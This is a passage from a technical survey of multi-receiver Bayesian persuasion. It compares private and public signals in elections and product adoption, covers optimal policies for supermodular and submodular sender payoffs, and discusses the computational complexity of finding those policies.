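Private messages can make a much bigger difference when voters disagree about which option is right in a given state. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives an example of a majority election in which the sender's candidate is certain to win with private signals and certain to lose with public ones. An election with seven voters and three equally likely states can have this property. One voter always supports the candidate. The other six form three pairs, each matched to a different state. Each paired voter gains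 ½ if the candidate wins in her pair's state and loses 1 if the candidate wins in either of the others. She therefore supports the candidate only if she is at least two-thirds sure that the state is her pair's. A public signal can persuade only one pair at a time, which gives the candidate three votes when four are needed. With private signals, the sender tells the pair that gains, plus one of the other four paired voters chosen at random, to support the candidate, who then gets exactly four votes in every state. Each paired voter always receives this message in her pair's state and receives it with probability ¼ in each of the others, so she just breaks even by following it. Her vote is also decisive whenever she receives the message, so she follows it whether or not she considers when her vote matters.

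### Exploiting the inference itself

Chan and colleagues limit the sender to monotone signals, meaning that a larger set of voters hearing "support" can never be worse news about the proposal. They justify this by imagining a sender who shows each voter a selection of independent pieces of evidence. Without this restriction, the sender can make approval as close to certain as she likes, whatever the voters' preferences.

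In the car ban example, with probability 0.99 the government tells all three members to support the ban, whether or not it is beneficial. With probability 0.01, it tells a randomly chosen pair to support the ban if it is beneficial, and tells nobody to support it if it is harmful. A member who is told to support the ban still thinks there is only about a 30 percent chance that it is beneficial. But her vote is decisive only if the government has told just two members to support the ban, which it does only when the ban is beneficial. She therefore votes for it, and it passes 99.3 percent of the time.

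Such a policy depends heavily on how people vote. A sincere voter would reject the ban, and Kerman and Tenev cite many experiments in which people vote sincerely. A strategic voter might also refuse if supporting the ban harmed her personally, since her vote would almost never change the outcome. Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Pivotal persuasion*, include such harm in their model. They find that private messages still make approval more likely than public ones do, but cannot make it certain unless at least one voter, deciding alone, would have approved the proposal without persuasion.

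Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, apply the same kind of reasoning to large electorates, where voters have private preferences and some private information that the sender cannot see. Without a sender, the majority almost always chooses as it would if everyone knew the state. Public messages, or private messages that are independent given the state, do not change this. But with correlated private messages, the sender can bring about any result she wants in each state, including the opposite of what an informed majority would choose.

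To get most voters to choose the wrong policy, the sender tells every voter the truth most of the time. Occasionally, she tells a few voters the opposite of the truth and sends the rest an uninformative message. A voter's choice matters only if the election is close, and in the equilibrium that Heese and Lauermann construct, a close election suggests that any informative messages were false. A voter who receives such a message therefore takes it to mean the opposite of its apparent meaning. Since the messages are usually true, most voters choose the wrong policy.

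Private signals can work even if the sender knows very little about the voters, and Heese and Lauermann find that they can still work if a large share of voters vote sincerely. However, their theorem shows only that there is an equilibrium in which the signals work, not that the voters will play it.

### Why independent signals reverse the ranking

Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, reaches the opposite conclusion about voting: private persuasion never does better for the sender than public persuasion and may do worse. Wang assumes that each voter's private signal is a separate draw from the same distribution, so the sender can't choose which voters will hear good news together or give different evidence to voters who are harder to convince. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference in results to this assumption.

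With independent signals, the government's best option in the car-ban committee is to have two members follow their signals while the third always votes against the ban. Every member hears "support" if the ban is beneficial, and hears it with probability 0.655 if it is harmful. A harmful ban passes only when those two members both hear "support", which has probability 0.655², or 3/7. The ban therefore passes 60 percent of the time overall, the same as with a public signal.

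The third member's behaviour is reasonable because her vote matters only if the other two have heard different messages. Everyone hears "support" when the ban is beneficial, so different messages prove that it is harmful. But the same signals allow an equilibrium in which all three members always vote against the ban. After a single favourable message, a member believes the ban is only about 40 percent likely to be beneficial, which is not enough to win her vote unless she can infer that another member has heard a favourable message too. The government therefore gets at most 60 percent, and possibly nothing.

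The difference arises because a sender who sends test results privately loses control over how they combine, not because she sends more signals. Wang shows that a sender who has to publish several independent test results does as well as one who publishes a single result, because she can make each test less informative.

The ranking also reverses if the sender can commit to an investigation but not to reporting its findings truthfully. Du, Li and Xu (2026), in *Going Public*, study a chairperson who runs a test, sees the result privately and then decides whether to propose a project to a committee. Once she has decided to propose it, she wants every member's vote. If she can speak to members separately, she will always send each one whatever message is most likely to win his support, so he learns nothing from it beyond the fact that she made the proposal. Public messages can therefore achieve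 everything private ones can.

In the main case Du and colleagues analyse, where payoffs are linear in the state, public messages can do strictly better than private ones exactly when two members each share some of the chairperson's interests but conflict with each other. When she openly sides with one member, she gives up some of the other's support, which makes her message credible to the one she chose.

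## What is the best private policy when receivers do not affect one another?

Arieli and Babichenko study a model in which each receiver's payoff depends only on the state and that receiver's own action. Correlating the signals therefore can't make anyone more willing to obey, so the sender can have only an intrinsic motive for correlating the receivers' actions. This simplifies the problem enough that the best policy is sometimes a short formula, even for a very large group.

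The state is whether a product is good or bad. Each receiver decides whether to adopt the product and wants to do so only if it is good. The sender's payoff can be any function of the set of adopters that never falls when another receiver adopts. Babichenko and Barman (2017), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, give the examples of a marketer whose production costs are not proportional to sales and a lobbyist who needs a certain number of politicians, all voting sincerely, to support a proposal.

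The sender also does not need to worry about which equilibrium the receivers will play. Dughmi and Xu (2016) point out in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* that if following a recommendation is best for a receiver, it is best whatever the other receivers do.

Suppose a seller has three possible buyers, Ann, Ben and Cal, and the product is equally likely to be good or bad. Anyone who doesn't buy gets 0, and anyone who buys a bad product loses 1. From buying a good product, Ann gains 0.7, Ben gains 0.5 and Cal gains 0.3. With no information, even Ann would expect to lose 0.15 by buying, so nobody buys.

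### How often a receiver will accept bad advice

Ann's willingness to obey depends only on how often she herself hears "buy" in each state. Let γ be the prior probability that the product is good, *G* her gain from buying a good product and *L* her loss from buying a bad one. If she hears "buy" with probability *g* in the good state and *b* in the bad state, she obeys when

γ*gG* ≥ (1 − γ)*bL*.

This is the single firm's obedience condition with a general prior and general payoffs. As before, the seller should recommend every good product to everyone. Setting *g* = 1 gives

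*b* ≤ γ*G* / ((1 − γ)*L*).

A receiver's persuasion level is the smaller of 1 and the right-hand side. It is the highest probability with which the sender can tell the receiver to adopt in the bad state and still be obeyed. With equally likely states and a loss of 1, it equals the gain from a good product, so the levels are 0.7 for Ann, 0.5 for Ben and 0.3 for Cal. The level was 0.55 for the firm in the investment example and 3/7 for each sincere member of the car-ban committee. A receiver whose level is 1 would adopt without any information.

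All of this assumes that extra adopters never hurt the seller. Suppose instead that she wants exactly one sale. She can no longer recommend a good product to all three buyers. Her best policy is to deal only with Ann, and she then sells 70 percent of bad products. A seller who wants at least one sale and doesn't mind more can sell every bad product, as we will see.

### Choosing who hears the advice together

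In the good state there is nothing left to decide. In the bad state, the seller draws a set of buyers at random and tells those buyers, and no others, to buy. Let μ(*S*) be the probability that she draws the set *S*, *V*(*S*) her payoff if the buyers in *S* adopt, and *aᵢ* the persuasion level of buyer *i*. Her problem is to

maximise Σ μ(*S*)*V*(*S*), subject to Σ μ(*S*) ≤ *aᵢ* for each buyer *i*,

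where the sum in the constraint runs only over the sets that contain *i*. The probabilities μ(*S*) must also be non-negative and add up to 1. If the same sales are worth different amounts to her in the two states, she can use the bad-state values for *V*, because she sells to everyone in the good state anyway.

Babichenko and Barman noticed that the maximum, written *V*⁺(*a*), is the concave closure of *V*. Researchers had until then used the concave closure mainly as a technical tool for maximising submodular functions, but here computing it is the sender's whole problem. The sender's expected payoff is γ*V*(*N*) + (1 − γ)*V*⁺(*a*), where *N* is the set of all receivers.

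The name "concave closure" comes from a geometric picture. Three buyers form eight possible sets, one for each corner of a cube. Each corner has the coordinate 1 for every buyer in its set and 0 for every other buyer, and *V* gives its height. The persuasion levels (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) are a point inside the cube. Any policy that uses the levels in full puts weights on the corners so that their weighted average is this point, and the seller's payoff is the average of the corners' heights under the same weights. The concave closure is the highest average height she can get. It resembles the concavification used for one receiver, but the coordinates represent how easy each receiver is to persuade rather than what the receivers believe.

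We can also draw the policies on a wheel with a circumference of 1. The seller marks part of the rim for each buyer, with a total length no greater than that buyer's persuasion level. When the product is bad, she spins a pointer and recommends buying to everyone whose part it lands on. She only has to decide where the parts overlap.

The table shows the number of recommendations under three policies for 100 bad products. Under each policy, Ann hears "buy" for 70 of these products, Ben for 50 and Cal for 30.

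| Who hears "buy" | Overlapping | Spread out | In pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann and Ben | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Ann and Cal | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben and Cal | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ann only | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben only | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Nobody | 30 | 0 | 25 |

Each buyer breaks even under all three policies. Ann, for example, gains 0.7 on each of 100 good products and loses 1 on each of 70 bad ones. The seller makes 150 sales of bad products in every case, so a seller who cares only about the number of sales is indifferent between the policies.

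### Supermodular payoffs: overlap as much as possible

A payoff is supermodular if the amount an extra adopter adds never falls as the number of existing adopters grows. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives the example of a seller who earns 1 per sale and whose production cost is half the square root of the number sold. The profit is 0.50 from one sale, 1.29 from two and 2.13 from three, so the first sale adds 0.50 and the third adds 0.84.

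Arieli and Babichenko proved that a sender with a supermodular payoff should make her recommendations coincide as much as the persuasion levels allow. On the wheel, every buyer's part starts at the same point, so Cal's part lies inside Ben's and Ben's inside Ann's. This is the overlapping policy in the table. With any number of receivers, ranked from easiest to hardest to persuade, the sender recommends adoption to exactly the first *j* of them with probability *aⱼ* − *aⱼ*₊₁. For Ann and Ben, this is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

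To see why, suppose the seller recommends one bad product to Ann alone and another to Ben and Cal. She could recommend one of these products to all three buyers and the other to nobody. Each buyer would hear "buy" as often as before and would still obey, and a supermodular payoff cannot fall as a result. The same exchange works for any two sets *S* and *T* when neither contains the other. The seller replaces them with their union and their intersection, and supermodularity means precisely that

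*V*(*S* ∪ *T*) + *V*(*S* ∩ *T*) ≥ *V*(*S*) + *V*(*T*).

The sender can repeat this until, for any two sets she uses, one contains the other. If she also uses every persuasion level in full, only the overlapping policy is left.

With the production cost above, the overlapping policy earns about 1.00 per bad product and the spread-out policy about 0.90, although both sell the same number. The seller doesn't need to know her exact costs to choose between them, because the overlapping policy is best for every supermodular payoff.

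A sender with a supermodular payoff can simply make a public announcement if all the receivers have the same persuasion level, because their parts of the wheel then coincide and everyone always hears the same thing. If their persuasion levels differ, a public announcement may not be enough. Ann buys 70 bad products only because she doesn't know what Cal has heard. Cal hears "buy" whenever the product is good, so if Ann learned that he had been told to refuse, she would know that the product was bad.

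A seller who counts sales shows how much this can matter. Her payoff is supermodular, since each sale adds the same amount as the last. With private signals she sells 3 units of each good product and an average of 1.5 units of each bad one, or 2.25 overall. A public recommendation has to be aimed at a particular buyer:

| Bad products publicly recommended, out of 100 | Who buys after a recommendation | Average sales per product |
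|---|---|---|
| 30 | Ann, Ben and Cal | 1.95 |
| 50 | Ann and Ben | 1.50 |
| 70 | Ann | 0.85 |

Mixing these three kinds of announcement only averages their results, so the best public policy sells 1.95. To keep Cal buying, the seller has to be more honest than Ann and Ben require, which leaves them with a surplus. Ann gains 70 on the good products and loses only 30 on the bad ones. Private signals let the seller capture this surplus by recommending more bad products to Ann and Ben without losing Cal as a buyer.

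### Anonymous submodular payoffs: spread the advice evenly

A payoff is submodular if the gain from an extra adopter never rises as the set of adopters grows. It is anonymous if it depends only on how many receivers adopt. A seller who needs only one buyer has a payoff with both properties, because further buyers add nothing.

For these payoffs, Arieli and Babichenko found that the sender should spread her recommendations as evenly as possible. On the wheel, she can lay the buyers' parts end to end. Ann's part runs from 0 to 0.7, Ben's from 0.7 past the starting point to 0.2, and Cal's from 0.2 to 0.5. The pointer always lands on one or two parts, so every bad product has one or two buyers, as in the spread-out column of the table.

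The three levels add up to 1.5, so the average number of buyers for a bad product can't be higher than 1.5. If each extra buyer adds less to the seller's payoff than the last, she wants the number of buyers to vary as little as possible around that average. The number of buyers has to be whole, so the best she can do is to have one buyer half the time and two the other half. For larger groups, the same construction keeps the number of recommendations within one of the sum of the persuasion levels. A seller whose payoff is the square root of the number of buyers earns about 1.21 per bad product this way and about 1.00 with the overlapping policy.

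Private signals can do much better than public ones. Dughmi and Xu give an example with any number of identical receivers and a sender who needs only one to adopt. With nine receivers, the product is good with probability 1/10, and each receiver gains 1 from adopting a good product and loses 1 from adopting a bad one. Each persuasion level is therefore 1/9. The nine parts exactly cover the wheel, so the sender always gets an adopter. A public signal persuades all nine receivers or none, and gets an adopter only 20 percent of the time.

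Anonymity matters as well as submodularity. Suppose the seller wants buyers to tell their followers about the product, and gets a payoff of 1 for each group of followers reached. Ann and Ben have the same followers, while Cal has different ones. The payoff is submodular, because Ben adds nothing once Ann has adopted. When the product is bad, laying the parts end to end in the order Ann, Ben, Cal reaches an average of 1.3 groups. The order Ann, Cal, Ben reaches an average of only 1.0, because the seller often recommends the product to both Ann and Ben. The order would make no difference if the payoff were anonymous, meaning that it depended only on how many buyers adopted.

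Babichenko and Barman studied submodular payoffs because they appear in many models of how products spread through social networks. Their results suggest that when such payoffs are not anonymous, the best policy has no general formula and is hard to compute.

### Reaching a target

A seller who needs at least two buyers has a payoff that is neither supermodular nor submodular, because the second buyer adds the whole payoff while the first and third add nothing. The overlapping and spread-out policies each attract at least two buyers for half of bad products. Recommending bad products only to pairs of buyers does so for three-quarters of them.

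The maximum is 0.75 because each success uses at least two recommendations and the seller can make only 1.5 per bad product on average. To reach it, she must use every persuasion level in full and recommend each bad product to either two buyers or none. The probabilities of the two pairs that include Ann must then add up to 0.7, those of Ben's pairs to 0.5 and those of Cal's to 0.3. The only solution is 0.45 for Ann and Ben, 0.25 for Ann and Cal, and 0.05 for Ben and Cal.

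Sometimes a lower limit applies. If the levels were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the seller could succeed with at most 30 percent of bad products, rather than the 60 percent found by dividing the total by two. Every pair of buyers includes at least one of the two wary ones, and between them those two can hear "buy" for at most 30 percent of bad products, so most of the first buyer's willingness goes unused.

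Arieli and Babichenko proved that limits of these two kinds are the only ones. For a target of *k* adopters among *n* receivers, ranked from the easiest to persuade to the hardest, the highest chance of success in the bad state is the smallest of the numbers

(*aₘ*₊₁ + … + *aₙ*) / (*k* − *m*), for *m* = 0, 1, …, *k* − 1,

or 1 if they are all larger than that. The reason for each limit is that a set of *k* receivers must include at least *k* − *m* who are not among the *m* easiest. For the car-ban committee, with three sincere members at 3/7 and a target of two, the formula gives 9/14. This is the probability with which the government's best private policy passed a harmful ban.

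The next table compares the three targets for Ann, Ben and Cal. It gives the seller's chance of success when the product is bad. The seller always succeeds when the product is good.

| Target | Best private policy | Separate lotteries | Best public policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three buy | 0.30 | 0.105 | 0.30 |
| At least two buy | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At least one buys | 1.00 | 0.895 | 0.70 |

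### When a public signal is good enough

Private signals have no advantage in the first row. Arieli and Babichenko derive a necessary and sufficient condition for a public policy to be optimal, using tools from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group might divide what they earn together.

In the simplest case, all receivers have the same persuasion level *a*, strictly between 0 and 1, and the sender earns nothing if nobody adopts. A public signal then earns her *aV*(*N*) in the bad state, because everyone adopts with probability *a* and otherwise nobody does. A public signal is optimal exactly when *V*(*N*) can be divided among the receivers so that every group *S* gets at least *V*(*S*), the amount the sender would earn if only that group adopted. Game theorists call the set of all such divisions the core.

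Suppose such a division exists. When the sender recommends adoption to a set *S*, she earns at most the sum of its members' shares. Each receiver hears the recommendation with probability at most *a*, so each share contributes at most *a* times its value to her average earnings. The shares add up to *V*(*N*), so no private policy can earn more than *aV*(*N*). Conversely, if no such division exists, some private policy earns strictly more than *aV*(*N*), by linear programming duality.

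If the payoff is also anonymous, the condition is that the sender earns at least as much per adopter when everyone adopts as when any smaller number do. Every supermodular payoff satisfies it, as do some others. Suppose a company sells walkie-talkies to four identical buyers and profits only from complete pairs. One buyer is worth nothing to it, two or three are worth 2, and four are worth 4. This payoff isn't supermodular, because the second buyer adds 2 and the third adds nothing. But if each buyer is given a share of 1, every group's shares add up to at least what the group is worth, so the company can do no better than a public announcement.

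In a vote among identical sincere voters, the sender earns 1 if the proposal passes and 0 otherwise. A division of this payoff must give the full 1 to any group large enough to pass the proposal, so only voters who belong to every such group, and therefore have a veto, can have a positive share. Such a division exists only if at least one voter has a veto, in line with Kerman and Tenev's result.

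The condition is much stricter when the persuasion levels differ. If no two receivers have the same level, the whole amount must go to one receiver. The sender must earn nothing unless that receiver adopts, and must lose nothing if everyone harder to persuade refuses. When the seller needs all three buyers, this receiver is Cal. If she needed Ben and either of the others, it would be Ben. A public signal that persuaded Ann and Ben would then succeed for half of bad products, and no private policy would succeed more often. A seller who counts sales doesn't meet the condition, because she can still earn something when any one buyer refuses.

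### When separate lotteries are good enough

A sender might prefer to run a separate lottery for each receiver, as the government could with its two firms. The signals are then conditionally independent, which means that once the state is known, one receiver's signal carries no information about another's. Arieli and Babichenko also give a condition under which such a policy is optimal.

If every persuasion level is strictly between 0 and 1, separate lotteries are optimal exactly when the sender's payoff is additive, meaning that each receiver contributes a fixed amount whoever else adopts. The exchange argument used for supermodular payoffs also proves this. With separate lotteries, every possible set of adopters sometimes occurs. If the union and intersection of two sets were together worth more than the two sets, the sender could gain by shifting probability from the sets to their union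 and intersection. If they were worth less, she could gain by shifting probability the other way. For separate lotteries to be optimal, the two pairs must therefore always be worth the same, which is true only of additive payoffs.

Separate lotteries are therefore optimal only when correlation makes no difference to the sender. They may still be a reasonable choice, because the sender needs only the persuasion levels to run them, and the seller who needs one buyer can use them to sell 89.5 percent of bad products. Dughmi and Xu prove that, with two states, separate lotteries always give a sender with a submodular payoff at least 63 percent of the maximum.

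### More states and more actions

Arieli and Babichenko extend both of their main results to more than two states. This is harder because a receiver no longer has a single persuasion level. The sender can recommend adoption in various bad states, as long as the receiver's expected losses there do not exceed his expected gains in good states.

Suppose a phone is equally likely to be sound, to have a bad battery or to have a bad screen. Two buyers, Dan and Eve, each gain 1 from a sound phone. Dan loses 1 if the battery is bad and 2 if the screen is bad. Eve loses 2 if the battery is bad and 1 if the screen is bad. A seller who needs only one buyer can recommend sound phones to both, phones with a bad battery to Dan and phones with a bad screen to Eve, so she always makes a sale. Under that policy, a seller who needs both buyers would succeed only with sound phones. Her best policy is to recommend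 every sound phone and a third of the phones with each fault to both buyers, which succeeds 5/9 of the time.

With two states, the sender tells each receiver to buy as often as the persuasion level allows, and her payoff determines only how the recommendations are correlated. With more states, her payoff also affects how often she tells each receiver to buy in each state. Once she has chosen those frequencies, she can use a separate wheel for each state and arrange it as before. The receivers' parts of the wheel should overlap if her payoff is supermodular and lie end to end if it is anonymous and submodular.

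Receivers may also have more than two actions, as when workers choose how hard to work or consumers choose how much to buy. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2023), in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, show that public signals are still enough if the sender's payoff is supermodular in the receivers' actions and symmetric across receivers, and if all receivers respond to their beliefs in the same way. This holds for any finite number of states, and the sender can find her best policy with the one-receiver method. For example, a team leader with identical workers can speak to all of them at once if each worker's effort is more productive when the others work harder.

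The best public policy is not always obvious. In one of their examples, an agency provides a service such as public transport in two markets at a fixed price. Its quality may be high or low, and consumers use it less the more they suspect that the quality is low. Serving one market makes it cheaper to serve the other, which makes the agency's profit supermodular. Small but positive demand is expensive to serve relative to the revenue it brings. If high quality is at least as likely as low quality, the agency should reveal nothing. If low quality is more likely, it should sometimes reveal that quality is low and otherwise leave consumers thinking that the two are equally likely. Demand is then either zero or substantial. The policy still works if consumers share what they hear, since both markets always receive the same information.

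### Adding externalities back

Arieli and Babichenko also extend the supermodular result to receivers who affect one another's payoffs. The sender's interests can then conflict with the receivers'. For example, in the two-firm investment game, a government that benefits only if both firms invest has to give them the same advice, even if they would rather not invest together.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2024) studies how to compute the best policy for larger groups whose members affect one another. It makes the problem smaller by sorting receivers into a few types, with identical payoffs within each type.

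## How hard is the best policy to compute?

Arieli and Babichenko's formulas cover only certain sender payoffs. For other payoffs, the sender has to solve a linear programme with one unknown, μ(*S*), for each set *S* of receivers who might hear "adopt" when the product is bad. With *n* receivers, there are 2ⁿ such sets. Twenty receivers form about a million sets, which standard software can handle, but fifty form about 10¹⁵, too many even to list.

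The programme has only *n* + 1 constraints besides the requirement that probabilities can't be negative, one for each persuasion level and one to make the probabilities add up to 1. A linear programme like this always has a best solution with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. Some best policy for fifty receivers therefore uses at most 51 sets, but it is hard to find which ones.

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, any efficient method must fail on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but these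 worst cases may be large or contrived. The best policy for a committee of ten is easy to compute whatever the sender's payoff.

### Planning by number

Suppose the seller from the previous section earns 1 if anyone buys and a bonus of 2 if Ann, Ben and Cal all buy. This payoff is neither supermodular nor submodular, because the first buyer adds 1, the second adds nothing and the third adds 2. The overlapping policy earns 1.3 per bad product and the spread-out policy earns 1. The best policy earns 1.5 by recommending 30 percent of bad products to all three buyers, 40 percent to Ann alone, 20 percent to Ben alone and the rest to nobody.

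*Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko and Barman, 2016) gives an efficient method for finding such policies whenever the payoff is anonymous. The sender plans by how many receivers adopt rather than by which ones do. For each number *k*, she chooses how often exactly *k* receivers will hear "adopt", and how much of each receiver's persuasion level to set aside for groups of that size. In the example, she sets aside 0.3 of every buyer's level for groups of three. Ann then has 0.4 left and Ben has 0.2, which the sender sets aside for groups of one.

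Arieli and Babichenko's formula for reaching a target gives the highest probability of a group of size *k*, given the levels set aside for that size. The formula takes the smallest of several sums, so the sender can replace it with one linear inequality for each sum. It also ranks the receivers from easiest to hardest to persuade, and the inequalities would not be linear if this ranking depended on her choices. Babichenko and Barman prove that she loses nothing by using the original ranking for every group size. The new programme has *n*² + *n* unknowns, or 420 for twenty receivers. With a thousand receivers, it is about as large as the original programme with twenty.

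### Submodular payoffs and the 63 percent limit

For submodular payoffs that are not anonymous, Babichenko and Barman give an efficient method that guarantees almost 1 − 1/*e* of the maximum, or about 63 percent. They divide the rim of the sender's wheel into many equal slots. Each receiver can occupy a share of the slots no larger than their persuasion level. Each slot then holds a set of receivers, and the sender's payoff is the average value of these sets. Filling the slots to maximise this average is a standard problem in submodular optimisation, and a known algorithm for it has the 63 percent guarantee.

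The proof uses *n*⁴(*n* + 1) slots. For 20 receivers, that is about 3.4 million, more than the million sets in the original programme, which would give the exact answer. The slots outnumber the sets for any number of receivers from 2 to 22. A coarser wheel might work well in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

Babichenko and Barman also prove that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the optimum above 1 − 1/*e* (about 63 percent) is NP-hard. Their proof starts from an auction in which the auctioneer divides goods among *m* bidders to maximize total value, and the bidders all value bundles of goods in the same submodular way. Earlier work had proved that no efficient method can guarantee more than 63 percent of the best total value in such auctions unless P = NP. The proof treats each good as a receiver with persuasion level 1/*m* and cuts the wheel into *m* equal slots, one for each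 bidder. Each good fits into exactly one slot, so filling the wheel amounts to dividing the goods. Babichenko and Barman then extend the argument to policies that don't use equal slots.

This makes separate lotteries look better, because no efficient method can improve on their 63 percent guarantee for every submodular payoff. But an efficient method may do much better on a particular problem. In the example with nine receivers, separate lotteries find an adopter for only about 65 percent of bad products. The best policy always finds one, and it is easy to compute because the payoff is anonymous.

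With more than two states, a policy that ignores the sender's payoff, as these lotteries do, can do very badly. Dughmi and Xu's example, for ten receivers, has one good state and 100 bad ones. Each receiver will accept bad advice in the equivalent of one bad state, and the sender gains from an adopter in only ten of the bad states. If her policy takes account of which ten they are, she can persuade a different receiver to adopt in each. A policy fixed without that knowledge can guarantee at most a tenth as much. Dughmi and Xu recover the 63 percent guarantee for many states, less a small loss, with a method that uses the payoff.

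### Why persuasion is as hard as choosing one set

Dughmi and Xu found a general test for whether an efficient exact method exists. It uses the dual of the sender's programme, a second linear programme that looks for the lowest upper bound on her payoff. With two states, the dual is to

minimise Σ *aᵢzᵢ* + *v*, subject to Σ *zᵢ* + *v* ≥ *V*(*S*) for every set *S*,

where the first sum runs over all receivers and the second only over the members of *S*. We can read *zᵢ* as a price for including receiver *i* in a recommendation and *v* as a fixed charge for each spin of the wheel. The prices *zᵢ* cannot be negative.

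If the charges for every set are at least what the set is worth to the sender, no policy can earn more than its average charges. A policy includes receiver *i* with probability at most *aᵢ*, so its average charges are at most Σ *aᵢzᵢ* + *v*. In the bonus example, a charge of 1 for each buyer and no fixed charge satisfy every constraint. The total charge is 1 for a single buyer, 2 for a pair and 3 for all three, while these sets are worth 1, 1 and 3. The bound is 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.5, so the policy that earns 1.5 is the best. The lowest such bound always equals the highest payoff, by linear programming duality.

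The dual has only *n* + 1 unknowns but 2ⁿ constraints. To check them all at once, the sender can rewrite them as

*v* ≥ *V*(*S*) − Σ *zᵢ* for every set *S*,

and find the set for which the right-hand side is largest. If that set satisfies its constraint, so does every other. If it doesn't, she has found a constraint that her prices violate. In the example, cutting Cal's price to 0.5 would leave the set of all three buyers worth 3 but costing only 2.5.

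Checking the constraints therefore means maximising the sender's payoff plus a sum of individual terms, here the negative prices. The ellipsoid method can find the best prices using only a polynomial number of these checks. It keeps a region that must contain the best prices, tests the point at its centre and uses any violated constraint to shrink the region. The sender can then build the best policy using only the sets found in these checks. With more than two states, each check requires one maximisation per state.

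The reverse also holds. Suppose we have an efficient method for persuasion and want to find the set that maximises *V*(*S*) minus a weight for each member. (A receiver with a negative weight always belongs in the set, because extra adopters never hurt the sender.) We can give receivers any persuasion levels by choosing their gains and losses, so the method lets us solve the dual for every choice of levels. A general theorem turns this into a way to check whether given dual variables satisfy all the constraints. We then fix the weights and search for the smallest *v* that passes this check. This *v* is the maximum we wanted, and the constraint that fails just below it identifies the set.

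For a given class of payoffs, finding the best private policy is therefore efficient exactly when this maximisation is. For an anonymous payoff, the sender can try each group size and pick the receivers with the lowest prices. A supermodular payoff stays supermodular after she subtracts the prices, and efficient methods exist for maximising such functions. The maximisation also yields a policy when extra adopters can hurt the sender, as they do for the seller who wants exactly one sale. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) proves that the supermodular case becomes NP-hard when some receivers can see what others are told.

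The ellipsoid method is usually slow in practice, but programmers can use the same check with faster methods that add one promising set at a time. If the maximisation is NP-hard, they can still try general-purpose software, with no guarantee of how long it will take. Prices can also be used to prove that a policy is good. For the seller who wants to reach two groups of followers, a price of 1 for Cal, nothing for Ann and Ben, and a fixed charge of 1 show that no policy can reach more than 1.3 groups on average. One of the policies described earlier reaches 1.3, so it is optimal.

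### Public signals

If the sender cares only about the number of adopters, the best policy with private signals is easy to compute. Dughmi and Xu prove that with public signals, it is NP-hard to guarantee her any fixed fraction of the maximum, even one percent.

A small version of their construction shows why. Five shops stand around a ring road, and a new station will open beside one of them, with each equally likely. A shop that expands gains 0.5 if the station opens beside it, loses 1 if it opens beside a next-door shop, and loses 0.05 otherwise. The city knows the site and wants as many shops as possible to expand.

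With private signals, the city can tell each shop to expand whenever the station is coming to that shop's site or to either of the two distant sites, and 20 percent of the time when the station is coming next door. Each shop just breaks even by following this advice, and 3.4 shops expand on average. With a public signal, two next-door shops never both expand, because each would have to think the station at least twice as likely to come to its own site as to the other's. Any three of the five shops include two that are next door to each other, so at most two expand. The city can always get two to expand by naming two sites that are not next door to each other and saying the station will come to one of them.

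Finding the best announcement is easy with five shops. With thousands of shops and an arbitrary map of which ones compete, the city would have to find large groups of shops in which no two compete, which is an NP-hard problem. The city's payoff, the number of adopters, is anonymous, supermodular and submodular. These properties help with private signals, but none is enough to make the best announcement easy to find.

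The construction has as many states as receivers. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, shows that the problem becomes tractable when the number of states is small and fixed. With three states, each posterior that the receivers might share after a public signal is a point in a triangle. Each receiver adopts on one side of a straight line and refuses on the other, so twenty receivers' lines cut the triangle into at most 211 regions. All posteriors in a region lead to the same set of adopters, and the sender's programme needs to include only these sets.

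The table gives the largest possible number of regions.

| States | 20 receivers | 100 receivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 101 |
| 3 | 211 | 5,051 |
| 5 | 6,196 | about 4 million |
| 10 | 431,910 | about 2 trillion |
| All sets of receivers | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰ |

Xu's method works for any sender payoff, including those that are NP-hard to maximise directly. Private persuasion with a submodular payoff, by contrast, is NP-hard even with two states. Xu's method requires that not too many receivers be indifferent at the same posterior. If they all were, the sender could choose any set of adopters there and would have to search all of these sets. Adding a little random noise to the payoffs removes this problem. *Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games* (2025) finds that problems in which people influence one another's opinions can also be tractable when the number of agents or states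 is fixed.

When there are many states, Xu gets near-optimal public policies for monotone submodular payoffs by assuming that the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state and that receivers will follow advice even when ignoring it would be slightly better for them. The running time is polynomial for any fixed tolerance ε, but its bound includes the number of states raised to the power 1/ε. With 100 states and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 10²⁰, so the bound doesn't guarantee a practical running time for a problem of that size. Xu also proves that the tolerance can't shrink in proportion to 1/*n* without making the problem NP-hard again.

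The problem also becomes easier if receivers decide in advance whether to follow all of the sender's advice, as someone might decide whether to install a navigation app. Each receiver then compares the average benefit of following the advice with that of acting on the prior alone. Who else sees the advice no longer matters, because the receiver decides before hearing any. Xu proves that the sender's problem is then exactly as hard as maximising her payoff minus an amount for each adopter, as it was with private signals.

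### Receivers who affect one another

*Persuading Stable Matching* (2025) points out that a model with externalities includes the model without them as a special case, so the hardness results also apply to it. Externalities also make public persuasion hard with far fewer receivers. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* describes a result by Aviad Rubinstein for two receivers playing a zero-sum game, in which one gains whatever the other loses. He showed that, under a standard conjecture, even a nearly optimal public policy for this game takes more than polynomial time to compute. The difficulty must come from the size of the game, since there are only two players.

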